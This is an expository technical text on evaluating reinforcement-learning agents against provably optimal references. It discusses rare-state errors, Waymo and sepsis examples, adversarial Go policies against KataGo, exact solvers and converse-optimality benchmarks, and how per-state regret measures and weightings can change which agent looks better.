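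Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they add nothing to a count of injury crashes, however often they happen. The regulator was concerned about Waymo's "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, and freeway rides had resumed gradually from late July. The published accounts don't give the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly, so they don't establish an error rate. They do show that a regulator can judge cars to be dangerous because of incidents that don't appear in a crash record.

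A reward that omits a harm is wrongly specified, which is a different fault from an agent's mistake in a rare state. Comparing the agent with an optimal policy for the reward as written can distinguish the two. If the optimal policy would also cause the harm, the reward is at fault, and an exact oracle built from the same reward would mark the harmful action as correct. If the optimal policy would avoid the harm, the agent has made a mistake by the standard it was trained on. A wrong reward can also do damage in the most common states. The two faults are likely to occur together when designers overlook a state because it is rare, and so pay little attention to either the reward or the agent's behaviour there.

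### Harm too rare to have appeared yet

Even a perfect measure of harm can give a misleading average if the harm has not happened yet. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

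n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, this comes to 275 million miles, as the rule of three would also give. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Other goals take much longer, because they require the fleet to have enough failures to estimate a rate. To know the death rate to within 20%, one needs about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes were:

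| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

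The largest driverless fleet they discussed was Google's, which had driven 1.3 million miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would also need methods such as simulation and scenario testing.

Ten years later, the same project, now called Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is close to the smallest figure in the deaths column. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only three events, the true rate is uncertain. But even an expected number of about nine, roughly the highest that is statistically compatible with three, is far below 58, so serious injuries are no longer too rare to measure.

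Waymo says it still has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. At the national rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet that had driven that far with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum mileage, and a single death would raise that minimum to about 435 million miles.

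Waymo itself makes a version of the expected-return objection, arguing that difficult situations come up regularly at this scale and that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars handled many of them badly. The argument is sound for situations that come up often enough. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles will have come up about 27 times. But one that occurs once in a billion miles has only about a 24% chance of having come up at all, so the crash record provides almost no evidence of how the cars would handle it.

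The failure-free formula also assumes a fixed policy, but the miles come from many versions of the software. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, who cautions that today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few for each comparison, so it gets a precise average over many policies instead of an imprecise estimate for the current one.

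An independent study supports the overall finding and shows that the average hides large differences between cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's own later figures put its injury crashes there 84% below the benchmark, so the 4% increase was probably due to chance. Waymo's results also vary by crash type. In its data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, while front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below it.

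### Different visit rates in use

The return gap measured in testing depends on how often each state comes up in the test. If those rates change, so does the gap, even if the policy and its mistakes stay the same. The commuter who always waits for a broken-down train loses an average of half a minute per trip when the line fails on two mornings in 100. If the line starts failing on 40 mornings in 100, walking to the station is still the best choice, but the commuter now loses an average of 10 minutes per trip from the same mistake.

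The gap can grow to at most k times its measured size if the regret in each state stays the same and no state comes up more than k times as often as in testing. In the commuter's case, k is 20, and the gap grows from half a minute to 10 minutes. If the agent never visited a state in testing, no finite k applies to that state, and the measured gap doesn't limit how large the gap can become when the state does come up.

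*Distribution shift* is a broader term for any difference between the conditions an agent learned in and those it meets later, including changes that make a correct policy wrong. For example, a commuter who takes the bus whenever the line is down may have no regret when the bus takes 35 minutes, but if roadworks slow it to 70, the same choice loses 10 minutes compared with waiting. Checking every state against the old optimum would not have caught this. But when only the visit rates change, a policy with no regret in any state still has none, so any loss comes entirely from mistakes the policy already contained.

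The Waymo case also involves this kind of change. Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles, and the company began taking passengers on freeways in California only in November 2025. Freeways are likely to present situations that seldom arise on city streets, so the record from city streets is weak evidence about how the cars handle closures on Highway 101.

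In one example from medicine, the agent's own choices cause the change. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection, and since at least 2017 researchers have used reinforcement learning to derive treatment policies for it from hospital records. The agent learns only from what clinicians did, and the records contain little or nothing about treatments that clinicians avoid. A policy that recommends such a treatment would take patients into situations the records hardly cover.

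*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes learned policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With no records of equally ill patients who went untreated, the algorithm rated options that were rarely or never tried as possibly better than treatments with known poor outcomes. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a similar criticism from 2019, that the usual treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rare ones can have high but noisy estimates.

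Noise can easily produce this. Suppose survival earns +1 and death −1, and 30% of the sickest patients survive with the usual treatment, so its average reward is −0.4. An alternative would save only 10%, and the records contain three patients who received it. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three lived, which would make the alternative's average at least −0.33, better than the usual treatment's. With ten equally poor alternatives, each tried on three patients, the chance that at least one looks better than the usual treatment is about 96%. An agent that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will therefore usually pick a bad one.

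Confounding is another cause of the bias against aggressive treatment, according to *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021). Sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often, so treatment is associated with death in the records. The paper's method reduces the bias, offers several reasonable treatments instead of one, and flags any that are uncommon in the data.

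An average calculated from the same records may not reveal the mistake. Researchers often estimate a new policy's value by importance sampling, which weights each recorded patient by how likely the new policy was to choose the recorded treatment, relative to the clinicians. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy that never treats critical patients. Since clinicians almost always treat them, the weights of those records are close to zero, and most of the deaths barely affect the estimate. If all 100 critical patients received treatment and 70 died, the clinicians' average for them is −0.4. The simplest form of importance sampling gives never treating them a higher estimate, 0, regardless of how many would have died without treatment.

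Nobody knows the exact optimal policy for treating sepsis, so the critics judge the recommendations wrong on clinical grounds. Their case is convincing when the recommendation is to withhold treatment from critically ill patients, but less convincing for finer choices of dose. Some of the odd recommendations also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. In the 2018 work, an agent with fewer treatments to choose from recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, and the excess disappeared when the researchers gave it more options.

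### An opponent who chooses the state

An opponent can deliberately make the agent visit the states it handles badly more often, whereas chance changes in conditions alter visit rates in ways unrelated to its mistakes. Suppose a game program always loses from a position that ordinary opponents reach once in 100,000 games. This lowers its win rate by 0.001 percentage points, which is too little for any tournament to detect. But an opponent who can bring about that position in nine games out of ten will win those games.

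Something similar happened in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by steering the game into unusual positions where KataGo blundered badly, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win consistently without a computer's help.

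KataGo was strong in ordinary games, and its average result was a fair measure of its performance in the positions that ordinary opponents produce. When an opponent can choose which positions to aim for, the relevant measure is the largest loss any opponent can force. The rules limit what an opponent can force, because a player can't reach every legal position at will, and in games with dice or cards, chance decides part of the outcome.

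Versions of KataGo that had trained against the adversaries still had the central weakness. A likely reason is that such training corrects the positions a particular attack has reached, but an opponent can look for others.

Proofs from a Go solver offer some evidence on why errors occur in rare positions. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined problems in which one side must save a group of stones from capture. Their solver uses a neural network to estimate who is winning and a search to prove the answer. One problem depends on a rare pattern in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return. In a position that Black wins, the network rated White's prospects at 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns may be too uncommon in the training data.

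The search eventually found the winning moves despite the network's error, so a program with time to look ahead can recover from a bad estimate. The network was also small, and an amateur player picked the seven problems partly for their unusual features, so the problems do not show how often such errors occur. Strong programs can also be weak in common positions. Shih and colleagues mention that ELF OpenGo, another program of the same type, often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that novices learn.

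### When rare errors can be left alone

Many rare errors meet none of these conditions, and the objection is right about them. In blackjack with a fixed bet, the most a player can lose on a hand is limited, the dealer follows fixed rules, and the cards don't depend on the player's weaknesses. For someone who wants only to win money at that table, the small return gap of Song's agent already includes everything its errors lose, whatever share of situations it gets wrong.

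If an agent meets its poorly learned states in at most a fraction p of episodes, and mistakes there can lose at most H in one episode, they lower the average reward by at most p × H. With p = 0.001 and H = 2, the loss is at most 0.002 per episode. A developer with limited time would do better to correct a mistake with a regret of 0.01 in a state the agent meets every episode. However, p must reflect the conditions of use and H must cover all the harm, and these are often the hardest numbers to get.

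A mistake in a state the agent never visits is harmless only if the agent is right to avoid that state. The commuter cycles because they would handle a line failure badly. If they handled it well, taking the train would be the better choice.

Errors in rare states also matter less when the system has a fallback. For example, Waymo's cars can request information from a remote human agent in certain difficult or uncommon situations. But a fallback helps only if the system detects that it needs one, and a network that rates a lost position at 0.99 gives no sign of uncertainty.

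## Where provably optimal reference policies come from

An *exact oracle* is a reference that gives the provably optimal action and value in every state it covers, for a stated model of the task. With an oracle, a researcher can look up V∗ and Q∗ and compute the state regret of any action.

Other references come without a proof of optimality. Human experts make mistakes, and so does the strongest existing program, as KataGo's losses to much weaker opponents showed. When an agent disagrees with either, it is unclear which one is wrong. The best score achieved so far is only a lower bound on the optimal return, so comparing an agent with it may understate how far the agent is from optimal. A model trained to grade actions can make the same errors as the agent, because both may have trained on few examples of the same rare state.

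The stated model consists of the rules, the probabilities of chance events, the rewards, any discount factor, and what the agent can observe. Changing any of these can change the optimal action, so an oracle is exact only for the model it was built from.

### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. One backward pass was enough for the commuter because a trip never returns to an earlier state. If play can return to a state, *value iteration* finds the values by starting with a guess for every state and repeatedly applying the equation for V∗ to the guesses until they stop changing.

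Suppose a gambler has one, two or three chips and wants to reach four. Each bet wins the amount staked with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses it. The gambler can't stake more chips than they have or still need. Reaching four chips earns a reward of 1 and going broke earns 0, so the value of a state is the probability of reaching four chips from it. The gambler has a choice only at two chips, where they can stake one or both.

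| Sweep | One chip | Two chips | Three chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The third sweep changes nothing, so these are the optimal values. At two chips, staking both is worth 0.4 and staking one is worth 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352. Staking one therefore has a regret of 0.048.

If each bet won with probability 0.6 instead, staking one chip at a time would succeed 69% of the time from two chips, while staking both would succeed only 60% of the time. An oracle computed for the first game would therefore be wrong for the second.

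In larger tasks, the values usually approach the optimum without reaching it. With a discount factor γ, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the researcher can calculate how much error can remain. An action is provably optimal once its value exceeds every alternative's by more than twice the largest possible error in the action values.

Each sweep covers every state, every action and every possible next state. This takes little time for blackjack, where Song solved all 4,600 cells in under 0.1 seconds, but a task described by ten quantities with ten levels each has 10 billion states.

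*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) extended the tabular approach to standard deep reinforcement learning benchmarks. Its BRIDGE dataset contains 155 tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. For every state in each task, a program recorded the reward and next state for each action. Some tasks have tens of millions of states, even though Laidlaw and colleagues limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, in some cases to keep the tables manageable. An earlier suite, Colosseum (Conserva and Rauber, 2022), used artificial tasks with fewer than 1,000 states.

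PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155 BRIDGE tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues counted a policy as optimal if it achieved the best possible return from the starting state. The tasks are deterministic, so a policy that doesn't randomise follows a single path of at most 200 steps. Such a policy could pass this test and still choose wrongly in millions of states off that path. A researcher could use the tables to check those states too.

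### Endgame databases

For the last stage of a board game, a program can work backwards from finished positions, a method called *retrograde analysis*. In chess, it lists every position with a given set of pieces, treating the same arrangement with the other player to move as a separate position. It then takes these steps:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
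3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then mark the remaining positions as drawn.

The last step works because a player in an unmarked position can always avoid losing. Suppose a player in position X can move either to Y or to a position from which the opponent can force a win, and the only move from Y leads back to X. Neither X nor Y ever gets a mark, and the players can move between them forever.

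The main drawback is the amount of storage the tables need. Adding a piece in chess multiplies the number of positions by roughly 100, and the tables for up to seven pieces, including the kings, cover more than 400 trillion positions.

These tables are also exact only for the rules used to build them. Some older ones leave out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so some positions they list as wins are draws in tournament play.

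### Exact search

A solver can also search forward from a single position to the end of the game without examining every line of play. Suppose it has proved that one move leads to a draw and is now examining a second. If the opponent has a winning reply to the second move, that move is worse than the first, and the solver can skip the opponent's other replies. This is the idea behind *alpha-beta search*. If a game lasts ten moves and every position has seven legal moves, there are about 282 million lines of play, but with the best possible move ordering the search needs to reach the end of only 33,613.

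This method can solve Connect Four. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each six spaces high, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions. A solver saves further work by storing results for positions it can reach by several move orders and by treating mirror images as the same position. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988, showing that the first player can force a win by starting in the centre column.

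A neural network can suggest which moves to search first without weakening the proof, as in the Go solver described earlier. However, if the search stops early and uses the network's estimate instead of the result of a finished game, the solution is no longer exact.

A proof for the starting position doesn't give the value of every other position, because the search skips many of them. To check an agent state by state, a researcher has to run the solver on each test position.

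### Mathematical theory

For some games, a theorem gives the optimal move without any search. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the right move, write each heap size in binary and put a 1 in the bottom row under every column that contains an odd number of 1s. The bottom row is the *nim-sum*. For heaps of 3, 4 and 6:

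| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Nim, the player to move can force a win unless the nim-sum is zero. With heaps of 3, 4 and 6, the nim-sum is 1, and taking one object from the heap of 3 makes it zero. The other 12 legal moves all lose against perfect play.

The proof has two parts. If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes the digits of exactly one heap, so at least one column ends up with an odd number of 1s and the nim-sum is no longer zero. If the nim-sum isn't zero, the player finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in that column, and flips that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can therefore do so again on every later turn, including the one that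 takes the last object.

The time needed to compute the nim-sum hardly depends on the size of the heaps. It takes only a moment even for three heaps of up to a million objects each, which have about 10¹⁸ possible positions, far too many for a table.

Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe applied a related theory to the end of Go games, when settled boundaries often divide the board into regions that no longer affect each other. If ten regions each have 20 possible positions, the whole board has about 10 trillion combinations, but the theory requires analysing only 200 local positions.

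In the simplest case, each region gives a fixed number of points to whoever plays there first. With regions worth 5, 3 and 1, a player who takes the largest first finishes 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 points ahead. Starting with the region worth 3 gives 3 − 5 + 1 = −1, a regret of 4 points. In many real regions, a move may threaten a second move in the same place, and the theory then uses more than one number to describe the region. The method doesn't apply if the regions still interact.

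### Building a task around its solution

Robot-control tasks usually have continuous states and actions, so a table can't list them all, and the optimal policy is rarely practical to compute. With *converse optimality*, the designer instead chooses the optimal values or policy first, then constructs a task for which they are optimal. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to build a benchmark.

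Control engineers usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so in these tasks V∗(s) is the smallest expected discounted cost from state s onward. For a proposed value function V, the *Bellman residual* of an action is

R(s, a) = c(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost. If the residual is zero for the policy's own action in every state, and never negative for any other action, then V is the optimal value function and the policy is optimal. This is the *Bellman certificate*.

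A telescoping sum like the one for the return gap shows why it works. For any policy starting in state s₀, the expected discounted cost minus V(s₀) equals the expected discounted sum of the residuals it encounters, provided the discounted value of future states goes to zero over time. Since no residual is negative, no policy can cost less than V(s₀), and the proposed policy costs exactly that. When V is optimal, R(s, a) is also the state regret of action a, measured in cost.

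A task with one number as its state shows the construction. Suppose the designer wants V(s) = 2s², with a discount factor of 0.5 and an immediate cost of 1.5s² + a². The action is added to the state, so s′ = f(s) + a, and the designer has to find the *drift* f(s), which is where the state would go without any action. One solution is f(s) = s. The residual is then

R(s, a) = 1.5s² + a² + 0.5 × 2(s + a)² − 2s² = 2(a + s/2)²

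A square is never negative, and this one is zero only when a = −s/2. The optimal policy therefore moves the state halfway to zero at every step.

The drift f(s) = −s also works, with optimal action a = s/2, and the designer can switch between the two drifts from state to state. With several state variables, the designer can rotate the drift by an amount that depends on the state. This can make the task complicated for a learner without changing the optimal values.

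Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, extended the method to tasks with random disturbances. If V is quadratic, disturbances with zero mean and fixed, finite variance add a constant to the optimal cost but don't change the optimal action. In the example, disturbances with variance σ² would make the optimal value 2s² + 2σ².

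Their general theorem has a gap. It requires the slope of the expected cost with respect to the action to be zero at the proposed action, but the slope is also zero at a maximum. Ouerdane and colleagues later ruled out maxima by adding the assumption that V is convex. The gap doesn't affect the quadratic tasks, because the slope of their expected cost is zero only at the minimum.

Before releasing a task, Ibrahim and colleagues also check its implementation. They confirm that the expected cost curves upward in the action, that the residual of the optimal action is close to zero on a grid of states, and that the system stays within bounds under the optimal policy. The grid check can catch a programming error, but only the algebra proves optimality between the grid points.

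### How far trained agents were from the known optimum

Ouerdane and colleagues report results for five widely used training algorithms on three families of tasks. The first is modelled on a jointed robot arm, with either random or fixed starting states. The second is modelled on a wheeled vehicle whose controls take effect after a delay. The third is modelled on a quadrotor drone whose motors respond nonlinearly to commands, and its results come from the earlier work by Ibrahim and colleagues.

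The table shows each policy's average excess cost as a multiple of the optimal cost. Zero is optimal, and 1 means the policy has twice the optimal cost.

| Algorithm | Arm, random starts | Arm, fixed start | Vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 | 0.59 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 | 0.61 |
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 | 0.76 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 | 2.18 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 | 1.44 |

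PPO was by far the best algorithm on the vehicle, but its cost was still about 17 times the optimum, which a ranking by return would not show. Ouerdane and colleagues describe this result as near the optimum, which is true only in comparison with the other algorithms. However, a ratio can exaggerate a small loss when the optimal cost is small. PPO's accumulated extra cost on the vehicle was only about 3 units, compared with about 4,080 on the arm with a fixed start.

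The averages also hide large differences between runs. On the arm with random starts, A2C and DDPG have almost the same average gap, but A2C's results are consistently poor, while DDPG's vary widely and a few are extremely bad. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 1,930 to 2,790 for A2C and 912 to 3,830 for DDPG. SAC and TD3 have similar tails of very bad results on the arm with a fixed start, and on the vehicle, so does every algorithm except PPO.

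These tails show variation between training runs and between versions of a task, so they don't identify the states in which an agent makes errors. The oracle could identify those states because it gives the optimal action and value in every state, but the published results are totals over whole episodes.

Two other experiments in the paper show how easily an oracle can fail to match the task an agent plays. In the first, Ouerdane and colleagues built two-dimensional tasks whose optimal action jumps at a boundary. SAC had the lowest average gap, 1.05, and A2C the highest, 12.97. One of the five task versions fails the certificate, so its optimum is unproven. According to the text, the results exclude this version, but according to the caption of the results table, they include it. The proofs also assume continuous time, whereas the agents acted in steps of 0.05 seconds, so even the proven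 optima are only approximate for the task the agents played.

The second experiment trained PPO on 160 generated tasks, half with the Adam optimiser and half with a variant called RAdam. The variance of the agents' costs relative to the optimum was about 2.6 times as large with one optimiser as with the other. But the paper's appendix gives the training cost as the squared distance from the target plus the squared size of the action, and by the paper's formula, the chosen policy is optimal when the distance term is 4.8 times as large. If the appendix is correct, the agents trained on a different objective from the one with the known optimum. The difference between the optimisers may still be real, but the scores would not measure how far the agents were from the best policy for the objective they trained on.

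### When the agent cannot see the whole state

In many tasks the agent sees only part of the state, and an oracle that sees all of it is an unfair reference. Suppose an agent guesses the result of a hidden coin toss and earns 1 for a correct guess. An oracle that can see the coin earns 1 every time. An agent that can't see it earns at most 0.5 on average, so even a perfect agent would appear to fall 0.5 short. A state-by-state comparison would also mark half its guesses as mistakes.

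Ouerdane and colleagues divide the difference in cost into two parts:

J(π) − J_full = [J(π) − J_out] + [J_out − J_full]

In this formula, J is expected cost, J_full is the lowest cost possible with the full state visible, and J_out is the lowest cost possible using only what the agent has observed. The first bracket is the *learning gap*, which better training could reduce, and the second is the *information penalty*, which training cannot remove. In the coin example, the whole difference is information penalty.

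To build an oracle for J_out, the designer replaces the hidden state with an *information state*, a summary of past observations, actions and costs that contains everything relevant to future decisions. For the hidden coin, this is the probability of heads. The designer can then apply converse optimality to the information state, while the learner receives only the observations and has to work out the summary from them.

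This works only if the summary consists of a fixed, finite set of numbers. For a general hidden state, the summary may have to be an entire probability distribution, in which case the formulas no longer apply. Ouerdane and colleagues avoid the problem by designing tasks with a known summary, and they acknowledge that the result isn't a physically natural hidden-state process. They give the construction and a formula for the information penalty in one standard control problem, but no results from agents trained on such tasks.

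The blackjack oracle is fair in this respect, because it bases its decisions on the dealer's visible card and not on the hidden one.

### A model estimated from patient records

A researcher can also estimate a model from data and solve it exactly. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) builds a benchmark this way from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis. It groups patients' conditions into 716 states and treatments into 25 actions, which combine doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Each step represents four hours. The probability of moving from one state to another after a treatment is the share of recorded cases in which that happened. Survival earns 1 and death earns 0, so the expected return is the probability of survival.

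The optimal policy, found by value iteration, achieves a survival rate of 88% in this model. The clinicians' policy, as estimated from the records, achieves 78%, and so does choosing treatments at random. Random choice does so well because the model allows only treatments that clinicians gave often enough in the same state. If the agent picks any other treatment, the model replaces it with a random allowed one.

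The optimum depends heavily on which treatments are allowed. Choudhary and colleagues allowed a treatment in a state only if it appeared there more than 20 times. When they lowered the threshold to 5, as in earlier work, the optimal survival rate rose to 96%, although only 77% of the patients in the records survived. They suggest that the policy chose rare treatments that happened to be followed by good outcomes. Consistent with this, its results varied more when they removed treatments from the model at random.

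A threshold of 20 reduces the problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. If the true survival rate after a treatment is 78%, an estimate from 21 patients has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 17 points for six patients. The optimal policy's advantage over the clinicians is 10 points. Value iteration picks the treatments with the highest estimates, so some of that advantage may be due to chance in the records.

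The 88% is nevertheless the exact optimum for the published table of probabilities, so agents trained on that table can be compared with it. After extensive tuning, DQN and PPO averaged 86% over 1,000 runs each, while Sarsa, an older method, averaged 79%. An agent that departs from the optimal policy in one of the 716 states has made a mistake within the benchmark, but the same choice may be right for a real patient. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to guide treatment, partly because its optimal policy may change the dose of blood-pressure drugs abruptly between steps, which can be dangerous.

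## Measures of error state by state

An oracle gives a regret for every state it covers, so testing a policy on thousands of states produces thousands of regrets. Researchers reduce them to a few summary statistics, and the choice of statistics can determine which of two policies looks better.

### Six measures

In the table below, Δ(s) is the regret of the agent's action in state s, and A∗(s) is the set of optimal actions there. Each state on the test list has a weight w(s), and the weights add up to 1. The researcher chooses the tolerance τ. The agent's t-th decision in an episode is action aₜ in state sₜ.

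| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Action-match rate | Σ w(s) over states where π(s) is in A∗(s) | How often is the agent right? |
| Mean state regret | Σ w(s) × Δ(s) | How much does a decision lose on average? |
| Worst state regret | largest Δ(s) on the list | How bad is the worst single choice? |
| Share above tolerance | Σ w(s) over states where Δ(s) > τ | How common are costly mistakes? |
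| First wrong move | smallest t with aₜ not in A∗(sₜ) | How far does the agent get before a mistake? |
| Longest correct run | most decisions in a row with aₜ in A∗(sₜ) | How long can the agent keep up optimal play? |

The first wrong move and the longest run require complete episodes, while the other measures need only a list of states. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, applied both episode measures to programs that play Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players remove squares from a grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses.

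Kong and colleagues left perfect games out of that average because such games have no first wrong move. This can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose an agent first errs at move 2 in five games and at move 20 in five others, for an average of 11. If more training makes the agent play the second five perfectly, only the first five count, and the average drops to 2. Kong and colleagues also report the share of perfect games, which would show the improvement.

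### Choosing the weights

Every mean uses weights, even a plain percentage of states, which weights each state equally. Adding two states to the commuter's trip shows how much the weights can matter.

As in the earlier variation, the line fails on 40 mornings in 100, and walking to the station averages 36 minutes with the best choices afterwards. Cycling now also involves a choice. After 20 minutes the commuter reaches a river and can take a path or a road. The path takes 18 minutes on the 90% of mornings when it is dry and 68 minutes when it is flooded. The road takes 38 minutes either way. With the best choice at the river, cycling still averages 40 minutes, so choosing to cycle at home has a regret of 4 minutes.

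Two route-planning programs, A and B, both recommend waiting at the station when the line is down, which has a regret of 25. Program A also recommends cycling from home. Program B correctly recommends walking from home, but it would send a cyclist along the flooded path, which has a regret of 30.

| State | Regret, A | Regret, B | Visits per trip, A | Visits per trip, B and optimal policy | Share of requests in use |
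|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Station, trains running | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Station, line down | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.4 | 4% |
| River, path dry | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1% |
| River, path flooded | 0 | 30 | 0.1 | 0 | 1% |

The last column assumes that people mostly ask for advice at home and then manage without it. The four weightings give these results, in minutes:

| Weighting | A | B | Better program |
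|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own visits (total per trip) | 4 | 10 | A |
| Optimal policy's visits (total per trip) | 14 | 10 | B |
| Expected deployment (average per request) | 4.6 | 1.3 | B |
| Uniform over the list (average per state) | 5.8 | 11 | A |

Weighting each state's error by how often the agent visits it gives the return gap. Program A does better on this measure because its users, like the cycling commuter earlier, never reach the station. This weighting is right for someone who will follow the program for the whole trip under the same conditions as the test.

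Weighting each state's error by how often the optimal policy visits it includes the station again. Nobody who follows program A loses 14 minutes, but a developer can see from this figure that correcting only the advice at home would not be enough.

Weighting states by their expected share of requests in deployment comes closest to measuring what users will lose, but it requires a forecast of those shares. If requests from the flooded path made up 11% of the total instead of 1%, and those from home fell to 80%, program A would be slightly better.

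The uniform weighting requires no forecast, but it depends on how the researcher divides the task. If the list had separate entries for three depths of flooding, program B's average would rise from 11 to 16.4 and program A's would fall from 5.8 to 4.1, although neither program had changed. Song's blackjack results are also affected, because the list of cells has a separate entry for the same cards at each split depth.

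The action-match rate depends on the weights too. Both programs are right in three of the five states, or 60%. When each state is weighted by how often the program visits it, program A is right 50% of the time and program B 80%, even though program B's trips take six minutes longer on average.

When agents are tested on different states, their scores depend on the difficulty of those states as well as the agents' skill. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its comparison of prompts, which measures the regret of each move using the chess engine Stockfish as an approximate reference. Different prompts lead to different positions, and an illegal move ends the game, so each prompt's average regret covers only its legal moves in the positions it reached.

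The effect of difficulty can be larger than that of skill. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, checked millions of human chess moves against endgame tables for up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result of the game under perfect play. If b of the n legal moves in a position are blunders, its *blunder potential* β is b/n, which is also how often a player choosing at random would blunder. A simple model, in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, fitted the results fairly well:

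blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for online amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the world's strongest tournament players. By this formula, amateurs blunder in 2.8% of positions with β = 0.3, and top players blunder in 8.3% of positions with β = 0.9. If the amateurs were tested only on the first set of positions and the top players only on the second, the amateurs would look about three times as reliable. A fair comparison of agents requires testing them all on the same states.

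### Which actions count as optimal

If several actions tie for best, the oracle should accept all of them. The oracle in *ReplayLens* (2026) breaks exact ties by taking the first action in a fixed order, so an agent that picks another equally good action counts as disagreeing. *ReplayLens* also reports regret, which is zero in these cases. Rounding errors can make tied values differ slightly, so the oracle also needs a small margin for ties. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) accepts any action within one millionth of the best value.

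In some tasks, actions are often tied for optimal. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had language models play computer-generated card games, some of which the researchers could solve. When two of the strongest models chose different actions in a solved game, both actions were optimal 83% of the time. Scoring with an oracle that accepted only one action would have counted at least one of the two models as wrong in every disagreement.

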